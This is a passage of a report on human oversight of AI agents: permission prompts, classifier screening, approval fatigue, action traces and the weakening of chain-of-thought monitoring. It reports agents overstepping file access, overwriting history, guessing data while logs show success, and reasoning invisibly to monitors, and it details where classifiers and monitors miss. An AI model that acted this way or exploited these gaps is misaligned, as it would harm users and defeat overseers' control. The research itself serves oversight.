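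These beliefs could affect how well the filter works, but the bandit algorithm uses only the players' average result. It could settle on a narrow margin because people choose badly when given more options, even if a sentence of explanation would have helped them choose well.

Players of the game also never saw what would have happened if they had put out a faded tile, so they couldn't discover a bad filter or learn when to doubt the agent. An operator could help coordinators learn this by replaying finished flights in a simulator with all commands open, including some flights in which the greyed-out command was right.

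## How AI agents ask for permission

The wildfire filter could score every possible action because the game listed them all. An AI agent that answers email or writes software makes up its actions as it goes along, so its overseer usually has no list to choose from. Instead, the overseer sees one proposed action and decides whether to allow it.

### From a proposed action to a prompt

At the centre of an agent is a language model, which only produces text. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured instruction such as "delete this file". A program called the harness reads the call and carries it out. The harness can also hold a call back, and Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe the checks that six coding agents apply at this point. A permission request typically arises as follows:

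1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. The harness compares the call with fixed rules, which allow it, deny it or leave the decision open.
3. In some products, a second model screens the calls that the rules leave open.
4. If the call still needs a decision, the harness displays a description of it, and the person allows or denies it.
5. The harness runs the call or reports the refusal to the agent, which then proposes its next step.

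Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a model screens the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing those in the project folder need no screening. Most other actions go to a classifier, which first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. In a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, this stage blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage reconsiders the blocked actions and lowers the figure to 0.4%. The classifier reads the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something dangerous.

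When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The harness prompts the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### What the description leaves out

Many prompts show the command the agent wants to run, which may reveal little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. In an example from their paper, a user tells Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt shows a dense script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. Short commands can be just as uninformative. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

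The Codex prompt also includes an option to allow the command and stop asking about "sed -i", which edits text in files. A user who chooses it to approve the one-word change described in the prompt also seems to approve later edits to other files.

Permission prompts also often fail to say whether an action can be undone. Among the reports in which the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent, 31% was easy to undo and 29% took substantial effort to undo. If the prompt looks the same in all three cases, the person has to work out when to be careful, as programmers try to do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and 69.2% of those asked about permissions were less likely to allow an agent to delete files. One interviewee asks the agent for its reason for deleting something and, if the reason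 is good, prefers to delete it by hand.

A prompt with two buttons also doesn't show the person what else the agent considered or what it will do after a refusal. It might stop, ask a question or try to get the same result in another way. The value of refusing depends largely on what happens next, as with the single open button in the drone experiment.

### Allow, ask and deny in current products

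Most products let users assign one of three responses to a type of action: allow it, ask each time or deny it. The defaults differ widely. Zhong and colleagues compared how six agents treat files when they use their built-in file tools:

| Agent | Changing files in the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Deny |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Deny |
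| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, deny changes |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow |

The first row describes Claude Code's manual mode. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

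The names of these settings can be misleading. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking even under "Needs approval", and the browser's technical log marked the call as not requiring approval. A user who trusted the label would have assumed, seeing no prompt, that the agent had done nothing that needed approval.

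Codex had a visible switch for review by a model, which was off by default, but the switch covered every tool in the session. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting and gave users no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings. In Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop work, users could not withdraw access to a folder from an old session. Companies update these products often, so some details may have changed.

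### Yan's experiment with three designs

A product can ask about everything, let a model decide what to ask about, or let users set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared these designs with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day, from sorting the inbox to a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass. The groups differed as follows:

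- In the approve-everything group, 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- In the model-screening group, a model let eight actions run and referred ten to the 44 participants, including all seven excess actions.
- In the own-rules group, 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

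All participants saw the same plain-language descriptions. The table shows how often they approved each excess action when a prompt appeared. The last row, calculated from Yan's counts, also includes actions that participants' own rules allowed or blocked without a prompt.

| Excess action | Approve everything | Model screening | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
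| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts about excess actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All excess actions carried out | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

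People who set their own rules blocked the smallest share of excess actions. After statistical adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of people with model screening (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time, because people also had to set them up.

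An action is called "excess" only because nobody had asked for it. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, so approving that call was hardly a failure of oversight. Excluding that call, the approval rates at the prompt are 32%, 40% and 61%, and the pattern is the same.

### Whether an earlier filter makes an action look acceptable

The experiment gives little support to the idea that approval rates rise because people assume an action that reaches them has already passed a check. People may make a similar assumption about software, taking any button that isn't greyed out to be approved.

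The fairest comparison is between the first two groups, because everyone in them saw all seven excess actions. Their approval rates differ by about six points. The margin of error is roughly 12 points either way, judging by the margins Yan reports for the other comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance.

The model hadn't approved these actions either. Participants knew that the assistant would handle whatever it judged to fit the request and ask about actions it was unsure of, so a prompt was a mild warning. Seven of the ten prompts in this group concerned excess actions, compared with seven of 18 in the approve-everything group. Participants who took the warning into account should therefore have approved fewer excess actions than the approve-everything group, but they approved about as many or slightly more. It looks more like they neglected the warning than that they were reassured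 by the assistant's filtering.

An "ask" rule sends every action in its category to the user without checking any of them. Someone who has just set four limits might still feel that any action they are asked to approve falls within those limits, but the study did not ask participants why they approved an action.

The approval rate in the own-rules group is high partly because of who saw the prompts. Ten of the 35 people chose "never" for private information, so they saw no prompt about letting the assistant read their messages. They would probably have refused, but those refusals are missing from the 74% in the table. The last row avoids this problem by counting every excess action. The gap with the approve-everything group then shrinks from about 26 points to 20, so selection explains only a small part of the gap.

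Recruitment is a second concern, because Yan first assigned people at random but later sent all new recruits to the own-rules group because it was too small. Among the 94 people from the initial phase, that group blocked 25.0 points fewer excess actions than the approve-everything group (9.8 to 40.2), so the late recruits did not create the effect. But this phase left 34, 44 and 16 people in the three groups, and a split this uneven would occur only about once in 600 studies if each design had been equally likely. Perhaps more people gave up when they had to set rules first, in which case those who stayed may have been unusual.

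The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that this set of rules protected people less, but little evidence about why. A direct test would show everyone the same action with a randomly chosen label, such as "passed an automatic check" or "flagged by an automatic check", or with no label.

### Why "ask" was the most popular rule

Of the 140 rules that people set, 114 (81.4%) were "ask", and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. People set few firm rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about them. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133, and "do it automatically" rules let through the other 15.

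Asking was often sensible, because a ban on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. Private information was different because no assigned task required it, but participants couldn't know this when they set their rules. Participants also often approved actions despite having expressed a clear preference against similar ones before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an example and later received a prompt about the matching excess action, and 24 of those prompts were approved.

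Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise, because it only postpones the decision. In the model-screening group, blocking all ten actions the model was unsure about would have stopped every excess action, but also three that the user needed, including the airport ride. When a person decided, necessary actions nearly always went ahead, but so did almost half of the excess ones.

The participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation in which they could not lose money or data, and they might have been stricter if their own bank accounts had been involved. They also reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs, so it would not have been possible to tell from their ratings which design protected them least.

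### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions may stop paying close attention to them, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone are little evidence of fatigue, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to disagree with it, though people can reject a safe plan because they want something else.

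In an experiment in the same publication, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do programming work in a test environment. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier had let through, so having a person review everything as well would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

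Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who answered that many prompts may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue can explain only a small part of the problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Testers were not protecting their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, so a programmer working on a live system would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The company published the study to justify making auto mode the default.

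The classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

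Screening actions with a classifier would not make prompts rare and alarming enough to keep everyone alert. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 83% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. It then blocks about five harmless actions for every dangerous one. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would still be right to allow most of them, and could easily get into the habit of allowing them.

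Programmers report similar habits. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 people about permissions, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. The true share of careful readers may be lower, since people tend to overstate their diligence.

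Impatient users also change the settings, where a single hasty click or rule can replace hundreds of later decisions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Many users have also created a rule that allows any Python command, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

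*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that a conscientious approver has to judge each step as an expert would, foresee side effects, and remember the agent's plan and earlier actions, all while pursuing their own goal. The paper argues that current interfaces do not support this work and that long use of automation erodes the skills it requires. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of AI use.

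### From approving to interrupting

People who stop approving each step can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found signs that Claude Code users were making this shift in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping).

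Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action to stepping in when something needs correction. That is plausible, but users who are asked to approve each step can object by clicking "deny", so they have less need to interrupt. The increase in interruptions may partly reflect objections that users would otherwise have made by denying a request. People who keep using a product for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who try it briefly.

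The reasons users interrupt an agent matter more than how often they do it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically about danger. Users evidently pay attention to whether the work is going well, but this is weak evidence that they would notice a harmful command in time.

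An interruption also comes too late for an action that takes effect at once and can't be undone. Such actions seem uncommon. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls in a session would make about four irreversible ones. A prompt is most useful for these calls, and an overseer can read four prompts far more carefully than 500. However, Claude classified the actions, and any product that relied on such a classification would sometimes fail to ask for permission when it should.

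### Choices beyond allow and deny

Agents already ask some questions that have more than two answers. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to seek approval for an action. Offering a choice between approaches shows the user a small action set, though the agent still decides what to include.

An agent can also let the user edit an action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user approve, edit or reject a tool call. If an agent has written a good message but addressed it to the whole company, the user can change the recipient and send it. If the user could only approve or reject, they would have to reject the message and hope that the agent guesses what was wrong. Editing works less well for a dense script, because a user who can't read it can't safely change it.

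A refusal can also be ambiguous. A user who denies a command to delete a folder may object to deleting that folder or to deleting anything at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate responses for rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach, so that the agent doesn't propose a slightly different command for the same purpose.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes a system that reuses an earlier approval only within set limits. For example, approval to search a project folder need not cover a search of the whole disk. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals, such as for messages to the same colleague, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tired user might confirm the proposed rule without reading it, so the software should at least make rules easy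 to find and withdraw. Only six of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

Mitchell and colleagues want designers to add friction, or small obstacles that make people stop and think, at strategic points. This could help with the few irreversible actions, but friction at every prompt would probably lead more users to turn the prompts off.

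For reversible actions, the software could act first and give the user time to object. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an undo button afterwards. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed and accepted them. While the agent works, YoloFS asks the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because disclosing a secret can't be undone. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. In 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as with ordinary permission prompts and needed less input from the user.

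These tests show that the user gets a chance to reject harmful changes, but not that a real user would spot them in a long list at the end. People may also not want to wait that long. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of only at the end. The method also covers only files. An email can't be recalled once it has reached a customer, so an agent still has to ask before sending one or delay sending it.

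## How an agent's steps are shown for checking

Someone who lets an agent work without approving each step has to judge the result afterwards, mostly from the action trace. Like a drone coordinator's sensor readings, the trace represents events the person did not see, and it can be wrong or incomplete in similar ways.

### What a trace contains

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied the trace of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Suppose a user asks it how much a family would save by buying annual passes for an aquarium. The screen then shows:

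- The plan, a list of steps such as finding the ticket prices and then the price of a pass.
- The actions, such as opening a page or clicking a button, with the agent's stated reasons.
- Summaries of each group of actions, which stay visible when the user collapses the details.
- Screenshots of the browser, taken at regular intervals. An icon beside an action opens the matching one.
- The final answer, with a summary of how the agent reached it.

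The agent's language model writes most of the text, while the screenshots come from the browser. A line reporting a successful purchase is therefore a bit like the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. A screenshot of the receipt is closer to a sensor on the valve, but it can be taken too early. Magentic-UI sometimes captured a page before it had loaded.

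Full traces are also long. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, labelled every step in 96 runs by other web agents. A run had 12.3 steps on average, but a person checking the answer needed only 3.1 of them. The rest were mostly page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

Few people read all the steps they are shown. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. They reviewed agents' work afterwards, but also restricted agents in advance, planned with them and watched them work. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), these developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews.

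### Three tasks for a person and an agent

In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent Magentic-UI three tasks at once. They all knew about agents, and they could correct Magentic-UI or take over its browser.

| Task | Failed attempts | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log counted an item that was not in the cart |
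| Save all tuna appetisers from a recipe site in a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll to the relevant section |
| Compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the youth price |

The figures exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often failures happen in everyday use. The rates also measure the final answer that the person and the agent reached together, which can be wrong even if the person notices the mistake. The agent guessed the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

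The failed pizza order is the simplest case. The participant had asked for pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. *ReUseIt* (2025) suggests that software should compare an agent's claims with the state of the page and flag any mismatch. This would be easy for a cart, which displays its contents, but harder for the recipes, because the software would first have to know how many there were.

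Some results were also a matter of opinion. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. One of the three also saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought this was probably good enough. A trace can show the user that the agent has made a choice in such cases, though it can't settle which choice is right.

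### Flowchart, citations or requirements

The second study tested three shorter displays on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. They imagined that they were returning to a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The full trace was always available beside the shorter display:

- The flowchart showed the most important actions in order. Clicking one opened the matching screenshot.
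- The citation display justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification display listed what a correct answer required, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covered only Fridays. For museum passes, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests.

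The table gives the results, with the counts calculated from the paper's percentages. For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Correct judgements of right answers | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per task | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
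| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The specification display seems to work best, but it beat the flowchart by only six judgements on wrong answers. Each display had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. People spent over two minutes longer with the specification display and went back to the full trace more often, which may explain part of its advantage.

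Participants ranked the original Magentic-UI display last for overall preference. Eight of them also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and they put the original first because of its detail. So people may dislike a long trace but still want it available.

### Why a reasonable process makes a wrong answer plausible

The most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Participants detected errors at the lowest rate with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on the process.

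In the aquarium task, for example, a sensible person would look up the daily prices and the price of a pass, multiply the cost of one visit by four and subtract. The agent can follow the same plan and still give a wrong answer because it guessed one of the prices. A flowchart box labelled "find youth price" looks the same whether the agent looked the price up or guessed it.

A reasonable process is good evidence for an answer only if wrong answers usually come from unreasonable processes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of an agent's answers are correct, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing a reasonable process raises the probability that the answer is correct only from 60% to 64%. Suppose the user instead checks the prices on the aquarium's website, and that 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong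 ones would pass this check. Passing it raises the probability from 60% to 88%. An overseer who trusts a reasonable process as much as a price check will accept far too many wrong answers. The problem may get worse as agents become better at planning, because more of their wrong answers will come with sensible plans.

A trace also lists only what the agent did, so it leaves out sources the agent never consulted. In the recipe task, a list of completed steps would not show that the page had more content further down. One participant complained that with citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested people on flawed chains of AI reasoning, likewise found that omissions were the hardest errors to detect. The students and mechanics who saw shortened fault trees had similar difficulty noticing missing branches.

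A list of assumptions can reveal some of these omissions. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, which shows all prices on one page, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State. On the Seattle Aquarium website, where residents have to tick a box to see their prices, it consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. The agent apparently followed whichever path the website made easiest. Hardly anyone would notice these assumptions in a list of clicks, but a user from Seattle would immediately object to "assumes you are not a Washington resident".

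The researchers wrote these lists by hand. A real product would need software to identify the assumptions, and that software might overlook the same things the agent does. In the third study, two participants reasonably suspected that a very short list of assumptions was missing something.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could use the web freely.

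The researchers compared the displays using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the original display and 230 with the new one. The 41-second difference is about 0.67 of the standard deviation, which was about 62 seconds in both groups. The correction reduces this to 0.65, and g is reported as −0.65 because the new display took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

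| | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence (1–7), errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

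The intervals are very wide because the sample was small. For accuracy, the data are consistent with anything from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. Even the time saved on finding errors could be chance, since its interval includes zero. That comparison also leaves out everyone who missed the error, so the two averages may come from different people and tasks. Across all answers, the new display saved only 12 seconds.

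The paper's averages also imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the original display and none with the new one. The study therefore provides no evidence that people caught more errors with the new display, though they may have caught the same number faster.

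The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted an answer were less confident when it was wrong (3.64) than when it was right (5.05). With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases (4.82 and 4.71). Doubt can prompt people to look again, and the new display seems to have removed it when it was most useful. This finding rests on only 11 missed errors per display. The interval barely excludes zero and is probably too narrow, because it treats several judgements by one person as if they came from different people.

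The researchers suspect that the green ticks are part of the problem. They based the ticks on the trace, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported it as met. One participant said a tick makes the system look completely certain. Different symbols for "the agent reports this" and "a separate check confirmed this" would be better.

Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, a program that picks out the web pages an agent's answer depends on and opens them live, with the agent's searches and filters restored and the key passages highlighted. Fourteen people each checked four answers with HANSEL and four with a standard display of the answer, the source links and the trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer.

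With HANSEL, people took 130 seconds when they succeeded, compared with 168 seconds with the standard display. Their average confidence was 6.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.82. They submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with the standard display, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the standard display.

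With the standard display, people nearly always went to the web themselves, and some redid the task. With HANSEL, they made half of their successful checks entirely inside the program. Checking there saves time, but someone who redoes a search may find a page that the agent never opened. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers had labelled as evidence. But it does make it obvious when an agent answers from memory without consulting any source, because there are no evidence pages to show.

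### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Most traces include the agent's reasons, on the theory that a bad justification helps people spot a bad answer. The evidence for this is mixed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow the science and maths problems from an Indian university entrance exam but mostly could not solve them. Each of the 125 participants judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. There were 25 people in each group:

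| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that written reasoning makes people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. That conclusion better fits the results for the one-sided argument. People shown arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven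 points could easily be chance.

An overseer's feeling of having understood is a poor test of an explanation. Participants most often said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer (83.0% of responses), although a different model had written it afterwards. They said this least often about the AI's actual reasoning (56.5%). When they did find that reasoning helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct, but about 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

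Explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer still answered correctly 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw an explanation by a language model. When the AI was right, people who saw explanations agreed with it more often (89.2% instead of 62.5%). Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, better than the model's 60%.

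One possible reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question contains the passage or argument it asks about, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. Participants in the exam study often lacked the knowledge to check a step in physics. An agent's explanation should likewise be more useful if it points to something the overseer can check, such as a price on a page. But *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people in earlier studies inspected the sources an AI system linked to.

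People seem to check more carefully when something has visibly gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, visibly failed a set of checks or contained a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and still felt confident. Some ran only generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. In an earlier interview, one user admitted not looking closely at an agent's work "unless it is not working".

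A trace should therefore make failures inside a successful run easy to see. If the agent could not find the youth price, a red "not found, estimated" beside the final answer would be much more noticeable than the same words in step nine of a log.

### When the reasoning is not written down

Showing an overseer the model's reasons also depends on the model writing them down. Many current models write a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and companies often show users a summary. The written steps can be useful, but they may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

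It may also become less complete. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Without written working, some can now do maths that earlier models could not, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that help people catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

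Written reasoning will probably continue to become a weaker guide to what models are doing, as OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts. The paper links the ability to reason without written steps to improvements in a model's initial training, which developers are pursuing because they make models more capable.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and its reasoning. If the reasoning leaves out an important step, neither the monitoring agent nor a person can read about that step there.

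When an agent reports no problem, that is now weaker evidence that there is none. If the agent writes that it is estimating a price or answering from memory, the overseer should check. But the agent may also guess without saying so. Its stated reasons can therefore help the overseer find errors but can't rule them out. The screen should give at least as much prominence to evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account, such as the contents of the cart, the pages it opened and the files it changed.
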